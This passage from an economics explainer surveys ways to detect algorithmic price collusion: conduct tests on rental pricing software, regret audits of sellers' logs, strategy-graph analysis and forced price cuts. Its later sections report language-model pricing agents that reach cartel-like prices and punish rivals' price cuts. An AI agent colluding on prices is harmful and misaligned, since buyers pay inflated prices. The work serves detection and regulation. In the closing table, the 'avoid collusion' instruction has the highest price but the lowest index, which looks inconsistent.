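The first estimate is very good, but an economist without cost data could not have known which formula to trust. All three versions also put market power highest at weekends, but it was highest on weekday afternoons, so an authority could not have relied on them to find the suspicious hours.

Other checks gave mixed results. In their 1998 study of the American sugar industry around 1900, Genesove and Mullin estimated θ at 0.038, when the true value was 0.107. They regarded the method as largely validated, since both figures indicate little market power. According to Kim and Knittel, a study of nineteenth-century whiskey found that the method overstated markups with every formula, and a study of British electricity produced estimates too imprecise to rule out either perfect competition or the true markup. Partial information about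 costs improved the sugar estimates but generally not the Californian ones.

### Rental software in the United States

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, applied a conduct test to software that recommends rents for American apartments. Their data cover annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019, and by 2019 include 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They searched archived websites, press releases and social media to learn when each management company adopted software and which product it chose. Unlike the researchers who studied German petrol stations, they did not have to infer adoption from prices.

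Lease Rent Options (LRO) and RealPage's YieldStar dominated the market. RealPage, which the US Department of Justice later sued, bought LRO in December 2017. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings, with a third of the apartments, used pricing software.

During the 2009 recession, buildings that used the pricing software charged about 4% less than similar buildings without it, but from 2015 they charged 2% to 3% more. Calder-Wang and Kim attribute this pattern to faster responses to demand, because coordination would not explain lower rents in a recession.

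The researchers then compared neighbourhoods. When the share of apartments using YieldStar rose by 50 percentage points, rents in YieldStar buildings rose by about 2% and occupancy fell by about 2 points. For LRO, rents rose by 3.6% and occupancy fell by 2.8 points. Faster responses to demand should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, so the opposite movements suggest coordination. But higher costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so the researchers also used a conduct test.

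The test uses estimates of renters' choices in ten metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2019. A typical building that raised its rent by 1% alone would lose about 3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raised their rents by 1% together, they would lose only 1.3% of their tenants, so coordination could be profitable. The cost model allows costs to rise steeply as a building fills up. The instruments use the number of close substitutes each building has and who lives nearby.

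The researchers compared a model in which each owner maximised its own profit with one in which users of the same software maximised their joint profit. A statistic above 1.96 favours the joint-profit model in the first three rows below and coordination across the two products in the last row.

| Users tested for coordination | Period | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| LRO users | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
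| YieldStar users | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| Users of either product, after the merger | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| LRO users with YieldStar users | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

The paper's main text gives 2.67 and 2.93 for the first two rows, which would lead to the same conclusion. The result also held when the researchers treated all buildings under one management company as a single seller, in case hidden common ownership explained the high markups. RealPage said it kept the two products separate after the merger, which fits the insignificant third result.

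The finding concerns users of each product as a group, across ten metropolitan areas, so it does not establish coordination between any two particular landlords. The test also provides little information about the degree of coordination. For YieldStar, every weight from 0.1 to 1 on other users' profits fitted the data significantly better than a weight of 0.

### How much rents rose

Calder-Wang and Kim calculate that markups in 2019 were $24.90 a month higher under joint profit maximisation than under own-profit maximisation. That is 1.4% of the average rent in their sample. They put the national cost at $1.5 billion a year, but $24.90 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.25 billion.

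The $24.90 assumes full coordination among users of each product, but the test also favoured much lower weights over competition, and those would mean a smaller effect. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out landlords without the software, who could raise their own rents when competing buildings became more expensive.

The estimates also depend heavily on demand. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) quotes an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim in which a typical building that raised its rent by 1% lost 4.8% of its tenants, compared with 3% in the later version. For an owner with one building and a rent of $1,800, the earlier figure implies a monthly cost of about $1,420 and the later one a cost of $1,200. The difference, more than $200, is about nine times the estimated effect of coordination. The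 inferred costs are therefore quite uncertain, though such an error need not overturn the result, because the test depends on how implied costs vary.

In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers made its own estimate of coordination's effect. It assumed that as the share of apartments using the software grows, the sensitivity of demand to rent falls steadily from the figure for a single building to the figure for all buildings together. Under that assumption, the standard markup formula and the earlier draft's figures would give rents about 5% higher where a quarter of apartments use the software. Estimates of harm based on the same demand study can therefore differ widely, depending on how an economist models the group of coordinating landlords.

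### Full buildings and shared information

*Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* (Doane, Froeb and colleagues, 2026) argues that coordination between landlords can't achieve much because apartments are nearly always full. Average occupancy in the United States was 94.3% in February 2026. If one landlord raises its rent and the building next door has no vacancies, tenants cannot move there, so the two landlords gain little by acting together. Two of the four authors have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

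This argument explains why the effect on rents might be small, but it does not show that the effect is zero, and the paper cites the estimate of roughly 1.5% as the best available. Buildings with the software were also not all full, with occupancy of 91.6% compared with 93.6% in other buildings.

Their point about waiting is a more serious problem for the conduct test. A landlord who rents out an apartment today gives up the chance of a better tenant next month. *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, the technical paper behind the argument, models the value of that chance directly as a cost. Calder-Wang and Kim include it only indirectly, by letting costs rise with occupancy. But the value of waiting also depends on how many nearby buildings have vacancies. If that number is related to the number of close substitutes, the exclusion restriction fails, and the test could wrongly classify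 a sensible decision to wait as coordination.

Shared information is another possible explanation, since landlords that learn more about demand from pooled data may charge different rents even if each maximises only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to allow for this in the same rental data. It calculates the range of costs that could explain the rents under one-round competition, whatever each landlord knew. Rents that would require a cost outside this range would point to the threat of punishment. The test is demanding, but it doesn't require guessing what information the software passed on.

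### What joint-profit pricing reveals about its cause

Even a perfect conduct test would not show how the sellers arrived at their prices. An authority that knew the unit cost was 1.00 would calculate the same weight on the rival's profit, 0.48, for both the punishing pair and the stuck pair. In the leader-and-learner pair, the leader at 1.70 would appear to put a weight of 0.67 on the learner's profit, although its objective includes only its own profit. The learner's weight would be 0.

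An error in a shared model can produce the same result. If both sellers rely on a model that puts μ at 0.40 when it is really 0.25, both charge about 1.70, even though each is trying to maximise only its own profit. Calder-Wang and Kim list such errors among the possible causes of the rents they observed, along with learned coordination, price experiments that rivals run at the same time, and an instruction in the code to maximise joint profit. They say they cannot tell which occurred or whether it was legal.

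Their comparison of neighbourhoods does make some causes less likely. If the software underestimated how sensitive tenants are to rent, a building with many overpriced neighbours should gain tenants and have higher occupancy, but its occupancy was lower. Simultaneous experiments are harder to rule out. When more neighbouring buildings use the same software, their rents move together more often and tenants appear less sensitive to rent. Rents would then rise and occupancy would fall as the software spread, even if no program was designed to coordinate.

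A finding of joint-profit pricing is therefore good evidence that prices are too high if the demand estimates and the exclusion restriction hold, but it is weak evidence of intent or agreement. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest using a positive result to justify further investigation, or as one piece of evidence alongside others. An authority with the power to obtain the software could then look for the cause.

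### Prices that change every hour

Most conduct tests assume that a seller sets today's price to maximise today's profit. That is a reasonable approximation for twelve-month leases studied with annual data. Calder-Wang and Kim warn against using their test for markets such as flights and hotel rooms, where sellers adjust prices as a deadline approaches and late buyers often pay more.

Hourly prices break the assumption in other ways too. In 45% of the hours in the Californian data, the market price was below the measured cost of producing electricity. The stations probably kept running because shutting down and restarting is expensive, so a station may accept a loss at night to be ready for the morning. Hours are similarly linked in online shops when sellers run down their stock or buyers wait for a better price. A test that treats each hour separately would attribute these effects to the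 sellers' behaviour towards each other.

Pricing software adds another difficulty because a program that is still experimenting does not choose its most profitable price every hour. Averaging over weeks or months would smooth out the experiments, but it would also hide a punishment that lasted only an afternoon.

Frequent price changes can reveal a lot about demand. If a program varies its prices at random and independently of its rivals, an economist can directly measure how many customers each price attracts. Costs are harder to measure, so a conduct test on fast-moving prices is most useful when the authority can obtain the sellers' own cost records and compare average margins over a long period.

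## Auditing a seller's own pricing data for regret

A pricing program that tries different prices records much of what a conduct test has to estimate, including how many customers each price attracted. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit based on these records. A seller passes if, for some plausible cost, it could not have earned materially more by replacing the prices it charged with other prices. The auditor does not need a demand formula, the program's code or any data from rivals.

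The audit is based on the premise that a seller is competing if it charges its most profitable price given its rivals' prices. A seller held back by fear of punishment does not charge that price, and its own records can show the profit it gave up.

### Two measures of regret

Suppose a seller has unit cost c, and in round t a share xₜ(p) of buyers would have bought from it at price p, given its rivals' actual prices. Its profit at that price would have been

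uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p)

If the seller actually charged pₜ in each of T rounds, its best-in-hindsight regret is

max over p of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)]

This compares the seller's actual profit with the profit from the best single price. Its calibrated regret is

max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

where σ is a rule that gives a replacement for each price. One such rule is to charge 1.57 whenever the seller charged 1.70 and to leave all its other prices alone. Both measures hold the rivals' prices fixed, so they ignore any punishment that a price cut would have provoked.

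If both sellers in the model market always charge 1.70, the two measures are equal, because there is only one price to replace. At a unit cost of 1.00, each seller could have earned 0.017 more per round by cutting its price to 1.57, so its regret is 0.017 per round. The regret shrinks as the assumed cost rises and reaches zero at a cost of 1.26.

| Assumed unit cost | Most profitable price against a rival at 1.70 | Regret from charging 1.70 |
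|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.017 |
| 1.05 | 1.59 | 0.011 |
| 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.007 |
| 1.20 | 1.67 | 0.001 |
| 1.26 | 1.70 | 0 |

### Why the audit uses calibrated regret

Best-in-hindsight regret and calibrated regret can differ when a seller charges more than one price. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, seller 1 has a cost of 0.10 and can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as seller 2. This earns it about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so seller 1 has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would have earned 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. It therefore has calibrated regret, which shows that it was not competing for the buyers who would pay more.

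*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* proves that high prices can pass the weaker test even when neither seller has private information. The proof covers a large family of programs that rank prices by their total past profit. A rival can first set its own prices so that one of the program's prices builds up a strong profit record, then change them. The program keeps charging that price until the new results outweigh the old ones. In the proof's example market, both sellers charge more than the competitive price for a fixed share of the rounds and earn more than under competition, yet the best-in-hindsight regret of both shrinks towards zero.

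A program that minimises calibrated regret is harder to exploit. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that such a program keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it charged each price. When it switches to a new price, it starts a fresh record for that price and soon detects whether another price would do better.

Nisan and Zerah also prove that sellers without best-in-hindsight regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices. But when they simulated two standard programs of this kind for a million rounds, prices settled at the competitive level. Ordinary programs may therefore seldom reach high prices this way by accident, though a rival could deliberately steer them there.

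### What the auditor does with the log

In every round, the seller logs the price it posted, the share of customers who bought, and the probability with which its program would have posted each possible price. The audit then has four steps:

1. The auditor estimates how many customers would have bought at the prices the seller did not post.
2. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have raised profit the most, and adds up these gains.
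3. The auditor repeats the calculation for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest total.
4. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the result is no more than twice the permitted regret.

The first step relies on the program's random choices. Suppose it posts a price of 1.57 in 2% of rounds, and 56% of customers buy when it does. For each of those rounds, the auditor divides 0.56 by 0.02 and records 28. For every other round, the auditor records 0. If the program posts 1.57 in two of 100 rounds, the average is 2 × 28 / 100, or 0.56. This method, called propensity scoring, gives the right answer on average even if demand changes from round to round. But a price with a very low probability produces a few large numbers among many zeros, so the estimate is very noisy.

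The original audit requires the program to give every price some chance in every round, which would exclude a shop that always charges 2.99 instead of 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops this requirement and measures pessimistic regret, which is the highest regret consistent with the log. If the program would never have posted a price, the auditor assumes that price would have sold as much as the next lower price the program might have posted. If there is no lower one, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought. The shop can then pass, because moving from 2.99 to 3.00 would add only a cent per sale.

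A seller that never experiments with its prices still fails the audit. If a seller in the high-cost pair has only charged 1.70, the auditor must assume that all customers would have bought at 1.69. The seller's apparent regret would be 0.24, more than its actual profit of 0.19. Under this rule, the seller must produce enough evidence that it competes.

Some sellers do not record the probability with which their program chose each price. If the program changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can estimate these probabilities from how often it posted each price in recent rounds.

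### How much data the audit needs

Hartline states how the required number of rounds grows. It is proportional to

(k × P / (a × r))² × log(k / f)

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, a is the lowest probability with which the program posts any price, r is the permitted regret and f is the chance of a wrong result. With enough rounds, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability 1 − f, and a seller whose regret is above 2r fails with the same probability. Sellers in between can go either way.

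*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* gives a version with the constants filled in:

n = 2 × ln(2k² / f) × (k × P / r)² × (1/a + 1)²

For the audit to fail the punishing pair reliably, r has to be about 0.008, because the pair's regret of 0.017 is then just over twice r. Suppose there are 15 possible prices up to 2, the program posts each with a probability of at least 1%, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of error. The formula then gives about 2.6 trillion rounds, or more than 80,000 years at one price a second. But the error margin after that many rounds equals r, and the proof requires a margin of at most half of r, so the audit actually needs four times as many rounds.

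By the same formula, a seller that flipped a coin between two prices in every round would still need 23 million rounds, which would take 43 years at one price a minute.

More experimentation shortens the audit but adds to the regret it measures. Posting each of the 15 prices at least 1% of the time means choosing a price at random in 15% of rounds. In the model market, this would cost a competing seller about 0.007 per round, or 3% of its profit. That is nearly all of the permitted 0.008, which leaves little room for the seller's other pricing mistakes.

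A loose threshold also allows large price rises, because a seller gains little by undercutting a rival when prices are only moderately high. If both sellers charge 1.63, each has a regret of about 0.008 and would probably pass, although the Collusion Index is about 0.53. At 1.55, the regret is only 0.002. Halving the largest price rise that can pass therefore means cutting the permitted regret to about a quarter, which requires 16 times as many rounds.

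*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that the bound is large and suggests using the audit for online markets with very frequent transactions. A website that can show each visitor a different price could count every visitor as a round, but no shop has the trillions of visitors that the bound would require.

The bound is so large because it has to hold however demand changes, and for every possible replacement of every price. A narrower test needs far less data. Suppose a seller randomly shows some visitors a price of 1.70 and others 1.57, while its rival stays at 1.70. About 5,300 visitors at each price would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.017 in profit per visitor. This tests only one alternative, which the auditor must choose in advance, and it assumes visitors decide independently, but a large shop could run it in a day. The full audit is impractical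 with its present guarantee, but a few well-chosen price trials could provide much of the same evidence.

Running such trials often would also make it hard for the punishing pair to stay at 1.70, because each random cut to 1.57 could start a price war. If the rival's program learned to ignore the trials, much of the threat that kept the price high would disappear.

### When the auditor does not know the cost

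The audit assumes whichever cost in the allowed range is most favorable to the seller, so a wide range can let coordinated prices pass. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* demonstrates this with simulations of two Q-learning programs that had no memory of past prices. The sellers' costs were 0.10 and 0.20, and the programs chose among 19 prices for a million rounds. In most of the 100 runs, they settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

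At its true cost of 0.10, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.30, the estimate fell to about 0.003, so an auditor who considered that cost plausible would have cleared the seller. The sellers had given their programs the true costs, but the programs found prices that would have been competitive for a seller with higher costs.

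This comparison left out the error margin. At 95% confidence, the margin calculated from the formula would be about 150, in a market where no price exceeds 0.95. Under the full pass rule, every seller in the simulation would have failed for lack of data, including any that competed.

In the model market, a much smaller error about costs is enough to change the audit's result. If the permitted regret is 0.008 and the cost range is 1.00 to 1.10, the punishing pair would pass, because its regret at a cost of 1.10 is 0.007. If the range stops at 1.00, that pair would fail, but so would the high-cost pair, which is competing. The authority can tell the two pairs apart only if it sets a different cost range for each.

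The researchers therefore suggest investigating costs case by case and requiring outside software suppliers to log the costs that sellers enter. An authority could compare those entries with invoices. A seller that entered a cost of 1.26 while paying its wholesaler 1.00 would have to explain the difference, though the price data alone would make it look competitive.

The audit also assumes that a seller's cost never changes. If two competing sellers' costs alternated together between 1.00 and 1.20, and the auditor assumed a constant 1.10, each would appear to have a regret of about 0.003. Both would still pass, but larger cost swings could make honest sellers fail. Logged costs would help too, because the auditor could calculate regret separately for each cost.

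### A wrapper around the pricing program

An authority could also try to prevent regret instead of measuring it afterwards. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* compares the audit with a pricing wrapper that Chassang and Ortner proposed in 2023. The wrapper is a second program that decides in each round whether to use the price the pricing program recommends.

The wrapper keeps a record of costs, prices, recommendations and profits, and it occasionally tries other prices. If the record shows that a different price would have earned more at the same cost, the wrapper shifts towards that price. If the recommendations do better than any fixed price for each cost, it follows them most of the time. A seller can therefore still benefit from a program that forecasts demand well, without anyone having to understand how it works.

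Suppose both sellers in the punishing pair install wrappers. When a wrapper charges 1.57 against a rival at 1.70, it records a profit of 0.321 instead of 0.304. The rival then cuts its price, and profits fall for several rounds. The wrapper attributes those low profits to the prices it charges in those rounds, not to the earlier cut, so it does not learn to avoid 1.57. Both wrappers would keep undercutting until prices approached 1.47. The same process would correct the stuck pair.

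Wrapping only one seller would not be enough, because that seller would behave like the learner in the leader-and-learner pair, and its rival could still profit by holding a high price.

The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and nobody has established how long that would be in a realistic market. A wrapper based only on immediate profit can also overrule sensible decisions. A new shop may charge low prices to win repeat customers, and a hotel may turn away an early guest in the hope of a better-paying one. The audit has the same weakness, since it would count both decisions as regret.

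### Whether a seller with regret is colluding

The table shows how the five pairs would fare with a permitted regret of 0.008, if the auditor had enough data and knew every seller's true cost.

| Pair | Calibrated regret per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing pair | 0.017 for each seller | Both fail |
| Stuck pair | 0.017 for each seller | Both fail |
| High-cost pair | 0 | Both pass |
| Leader and learner | 0.030 for the leader, 0 for the learner | Only the leader fails |
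| Shared-model pair | 0.003 in cold weeks, 0 otherwise | Both pass |

The stuck pair fails the audit although neither seller has a collusive strategy. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller may fail without colluding, and claim only that a seller with low regret is not colluding. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist who worked on the study of high prices without threats, objects to penalising sellers with high regret. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," he said in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, and that has not historically been illegal, he added.

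The audit's designers reply that sellers use pricing software to make money, and that good programs are easy to obtain. Some programs guarantee low calibrated regret whatever the rivals do. One design runs a separate learner for each possible price to find what the seller should have charged when it used that price. With 15 prices and full information about what each would have earned, the guarantee in Hartline's review implies a regret below 0.008 after about 2.5 million rounds. That is also slow, but proving the same thing to an auditor takes about a million times as many rounds.

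This reply is a convincing reason to make the two stuck sellers change their software, but a poor reason to call their past conduct collusion, because neither relied on the other to keep prices high.

In the leader-and-learner pair, the leader, which charges 1.70, has the highest regret of all. Against a learner charging 1.57, it could have earned 0.265 instead of 0.235 by charging about 1.52, but only if the learner had not lowered its own price in response.

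The audit deliberately leaves out how a learner would have reacted to different prices. Some programs compare their profit with what they would have earned from a different strategy, including how rivals would have responded. Hartline and colleagues consider such programs problematic because they can learn to sustain prices that are not the best response in any single round. A seller that takes its rivals' reactions into account can keep prices high by making threats or by getting a learner to raise its prices, as the leader does.

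In Quanta Magazine, Hartline argues that collusion takes two parties and that a single seller must always be able to avoid it. Hartline's review calls the leader "non-competitive" rather than colluding, and calls the learner competitive. It adds that nobody can distinguish a calculating leader from a seller that posts a high price without knowing whether it is a good one. A failed audit therefore establishes that a seller did not make the most profitable response to its rivals, but not why, or that anyone else took part.

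Because each seller must be able to pass the audit alone, a seller can comply without knowing what software its rivals use, and the learner does not fail because of the leader's choices. Sellers can also pass when their prices move together. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, every hotel in a business district knows that demand is higher during the week. If each hotel raises its weekday price because that is its best response, none has regret.

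Later work questions whether sellers can avoid such correlations. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, studied programs that learn only from their own results. They proved that, in some games, two such programs cannot both eliminate calibrated regret without each one's choices revealing information about the other's. At least one program uses that information to earn more than any single fixed action would have. They conclude that rules requiring pricing programs to be fully independent conflict with competitive learning.

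The proof covers a broad class of programs but only specially constructed games. The paper cites work in which standard programs reach independent, competitive prices in certain pricing games. The result is a good reason not to treat every correlation between prices as an illegal exchange of information, but it does not show that such correlations are unavoidable in every market.

Hartline's group also defends judging sellers by their results instead of their software. Suppose a seller secretly flips a coin to choose between a competitive program and a collusive one, and ends up running the competitive one. The seller passes the audit, even if the auditor learns about the coin flip. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* argues that the seller should pass because buyers paid competitive prices. It also proves that no audit based only on the log could measure the average regret across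 both programs.

Auditing the log is a reasonable way to decide whether buyers have already paid too much, but a pass covers only the period in the log. The seller could switch to a collusive program next month, and even the program it used could respond differently to rival behavior that the log does not cover. An authority would have to run the software to see how it responds in those cases.

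## Testing the pricing software directly

With a copy of the pricing software, an authority can test how the software would respond to prices that nobody has charged yet. It can also read the code, any prompts and any written reasoning, and it can force one seller's price down in a simulated market and watch how the other responds. These examinations could distinguish between the punishing, stuck and high-cost pairs, which is not possible with price data alone.

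### Reading the code

Code is most useful for ruling out explanations. A program that receives neither its rival's prices nor its own recent sales cannot respond to a rival's price cut. A learning program with a discount factor of zero ignores future profits, so it cannot learn that a price war would make a cut unprofitable.

Code is less useful for telling the punishing pair from the stuck pair, because both could run the same Q-learning program. The pairs would differ only in the 3,375 numbers that each program learned, and no single number amounts to a threat. The high-cost pair could run that program too, but with a unit cost of 1.26 as an input.

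The code also contains settings that the seller chose, such as the learning rate, the discount factor and how often the program experiments. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue that sellers who choose these settings independently will reach nearly competitive prices. If so, persistently high prices suggest that somebody coordinated the settings.

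The researchers simulated a market with seven possible prices, no costs and buyers who all go to the cheapest seller. Each seller could choose from 1,000 combinations of settings for its pricing program, and the researchers ran all one million pairings 40 times each. Only one pairing left neither seller able to earn more by changing its own settings. In that pairing, both programs experimented in about 28% of rounds and gave little weight to future profit, and their prices were erratic and slightly above the competitive level.

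The proposed test checks whether real prices show the same pattern: they are erratic, the two sellers' prices look alike, and the average is near the bottom of the range. A statistical test then compares the observed prices with simulated ones and, if they don't match, rejects the hypothesis that the sellers chose their settings independently.

The test would reject that hypothesis for all three pairs, including the high-cost pair, simply because their prices are steady. Few shops would set more than a quarter of their prices at random. The search also covered only fixed rates of experimentation, so it could not show whether a seller would gain by experimenting less over time, as Calvano's programs did. Two sellers might also both keep a supplier's default settings without consulting each other. A mismatch is a good reason to ask how each seller chose its settings, but weak evidence that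 they chose them together. Carissimo and colleagues say their greatest limitation is not knowing which algorithms companies use.

### Entering invented prices

An examiner who has a frozen policy can feed it a hypothetical previous round. Suppose seller 1 charged 1.70 in that round and its rival charged one of the prices in the first column below. The other columns show what seller 1's software would charge next, assuming that the punishing pair never stops punishing a price cut and that the high-cost pair's software always picks the most profitable reply.

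| Rival's last price | Punishing pair | Stuck pair | High-cost pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.70 | 1.66 |
| 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 1.85 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.75 |

The punishing seller cuts its price by 1.8 times as much as its rival did, and the high-cost seller by only 0.3 times as much. The examiner can compare these reactions with a competitive benchmark. With logit demand, a competing seller follows a small change in its rival's price by

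s₁ × s₂ / (1 − s₁)

per unit of the change, where s₁ is its own share of buyers and s₂ is its rival's. At 1.70 both shares are 0.435, which gives 0.33. The formula does not include the seller's cost, so the examiner could clear the high-cost pair without knowing it. But the shares include people who buy nothing, and an authority would have to estimate how many of those there are. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put the competitive response in this market at between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut.

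A high-cost seller might also use software that adds a fixed margin to its cost and ignores its rival. It would then charge 1.70 in every row, like the stuck seller. The examiner could tell the two apart by entering a higher cost, which would raise only the high-cost seller's price.

### Mapping every response

Eschenbaum and Meylahn extend this method to every situation that two programs could face. Using both sellers' frozen policies, they record which pair of prices follows each possible pair of last prices. They draw the results as a strategy graph, in which each price pair is a point with one arrow leading to the next pair. The arrows always lead to a resting state, either a single price pair that repeats forever or a loop of several pairs.

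They started with a version of the model market in which each seller can charge only the competitive price of 1.47, the monopoly price or the midpoint, 1.70, which gives nine price pairs. If both programs always charge 1.47, all nine pairs lead directly to the resting state. Suppose both programs instead hold 1.70, respond to any departure from it by charging 1.47 for one round, and then return to 1.70. Seven of the pairs then lead to the punishment state, where both charge 1.47, and the programs return to 1.70 only from there.

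Three measures capture this difference. The bottleneck measure is the largest number of return paths that pass through any one state, including the path that starts there. It is 1 for the competitive programs and 8 for the punishing ones. The number of states that lead directly to the resting state, counting the resting state itself, is 9 for the competitive programs and 2 for the punishing ones. The average number of steps to the resting state is 0.89 for the competitive programs and 1.67 for the punishing ones. An auditor can calculate all three without knowing costs, demand or even which price each state represents.

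Eschenbaum and Meylahn then examined all 101 equilibria of the three-price game. An equilibrium here is a pair of pricing rules where neither seller could gain by changing only its own rule. The table gives each measure's average and its correlation with the Collusion Index.

| | Number | Paths through the busiest state | Direct entries | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria classed as competitive | 28 | 1.00 | 6.75 | 0.85 |
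| Equilibria at 1.70 | 48 | 5.33 | 4.33 | 1.38 |
| Equilibria at the monopoly price | 25 | 7.52 | 2.48 | 1.96 |
| Correlation across all equilibria | 101 | 0.94 | −0.83 | 0.87 |
| Correlation across trained programs | 1,800 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.57 |

However, 27 of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive contain a hidden strategy of permanent punishment. The sellers would hold a high price if they started there, but after one cut they would charge 1.47 from then on. No other state leads back to the high price, so it is cut off from the rest of the diagram, and the measures miss it because they use only the largest connected group of states.

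The punishing pair in the earlier table follows this rule, and the measures would class it as competitive. They would give nearly the same result for the stuck pair as for the high-cost pair, because in the three-price market all nine arrows for each pair lead straight to 1.70. An authority can avoid misclassifying the punishing pair by starting from the price the sellers charge. If both charge 1.70 and the diagram shows that a single cut would send them to 1.47 permanently, the authority has found the punishment, even if the summary measures class the pair as competitive.

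The 1,800 trained pairs used Calvano's version of Q-learning, with 15 prices, 225 states and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. These programs almost never learned permanent punishment. Among the pairs with a discount factor of 0.95 and an index above 0.8, the busiest state typically lay on 223 of 224 return paths. But the measure's correlation with the index was 0.67, so it accounts for only about 45% of the variation in the index. Eschenbaum and Meylahn also offer no cutoff above which an authority should act.

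The bottleneck can also remain after coordination ends. When programs that had not trained together were paired, the average index fell from 0.65 to 0.14, but an average of 89 return paths still ran through one state. Among these new pairs, the bottleneck measure had almost no correlation with the index. An auditor could therefore flag a program for behavior it learned against a previous rival, even though it now competes.

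According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, Zhou's *Beyond Price Traces* (2026) uses the same kind of diagram but adds prices. It classifies each resting state by its price and by how many other states lead to it, and studies changes that would remove the high-priced ones. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), describes a risk score that combines the same two factors. The score multiplies each resting price's excess over a threshold by the share of states that lead to that resting state.

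With the threshold at the competitive price, the stuck pair would score 0.5 in the three-price market, because 1.70 is halfway to the monopoly price and every state leads to it. The permanently punishing pair would score 0.06, because only one state in nine leads to 1.70. An authority that used the wrong cost would also give the high-cost pair 0.5. The score is a reasonable measure of how reliably software returns to high prices, but a poor test for punishment.

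### Forcing a price cut

Even a complete diagram doesn't show whether the price stays high because of the rival's response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* by repeating Calvano's forced price cut on 1,024 pairs of frozen Q-learning programs. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut lost money overall in 92% of pairs.

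They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 pairs the rival again lowered its price, whereas a competing seller would have raised it. Nearly all the trained pairs later returned to their old prices, but so did 70% of pairs whose tables contained random numbers. Returning to the old price is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate strategy.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable series of prices each program could have charged against its rival's frozen policy. These prices would have earned an average of 17.5% more than the program's actual prices, and both programs had already found them in only one pair. In five pairs that trained for longer, the gain was 10.4%. The researchers conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable deviations, not because punishment deters them.

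That conclusion is too strong for a real market. To find the most profitable plan, a seller would need its rival's entire table, and the rival would have to leave that table unchanged. A seller is much more likely to try a brief price cut, and the rival's response usually made such cuts unprofitable. These programs partly resemble both the punishing pair and the stuck pair, and commercial software may not fit neatly into either category.

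Tran and Yu adapted the forced cut to language models. They copied a market partway through, cut one seller's price by 10% in the copy, and compared the rival's next price there with its next price in the original. They counted a response as enforcement if it was larger than that of a seller pricing competitively and the cut lost money. The second condition matters because some ordinary pricing software matches every price cut in full.

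Researchers trained one small model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. Two copies of the first model charged twice their cost and earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. Two copies of the second charged the same price and earned 1.49 times the competitive profit. Price data could not have distinguished the two pairs, but they responded differently to a 10% price cut. Copies of the first model ignored the cut, which made it profitable, while copies of the second matched it, which made it unprofitable.

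The second result was fragile. It occurred in only four of nine training runs, and in the main example, price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money. An examiner should therefore try several sizes of cut. Of the nine untrained models tested as pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished cuts. It matched them almost exactly, but reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions.

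Language models also make the comparison noisier because the same input can produce different answers. When Tran and Yu ran models on their own servers, the original and an unaltered copy gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of cases. Through OpenAI's remote service, the figure was 23% to 45%. An authority without its own copy of the model would need to repeat the test many more times.

### What prompts can show

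A prompt that tells an agent to follow its rivals' price increases is good evidence of what the seller wanted, but an innocent prompt is much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested different instructions on a small DeepSeek reasoning model in the two-seller model market.

| Instruction | Average price | Collusion Index |
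|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit, with encouragement to collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
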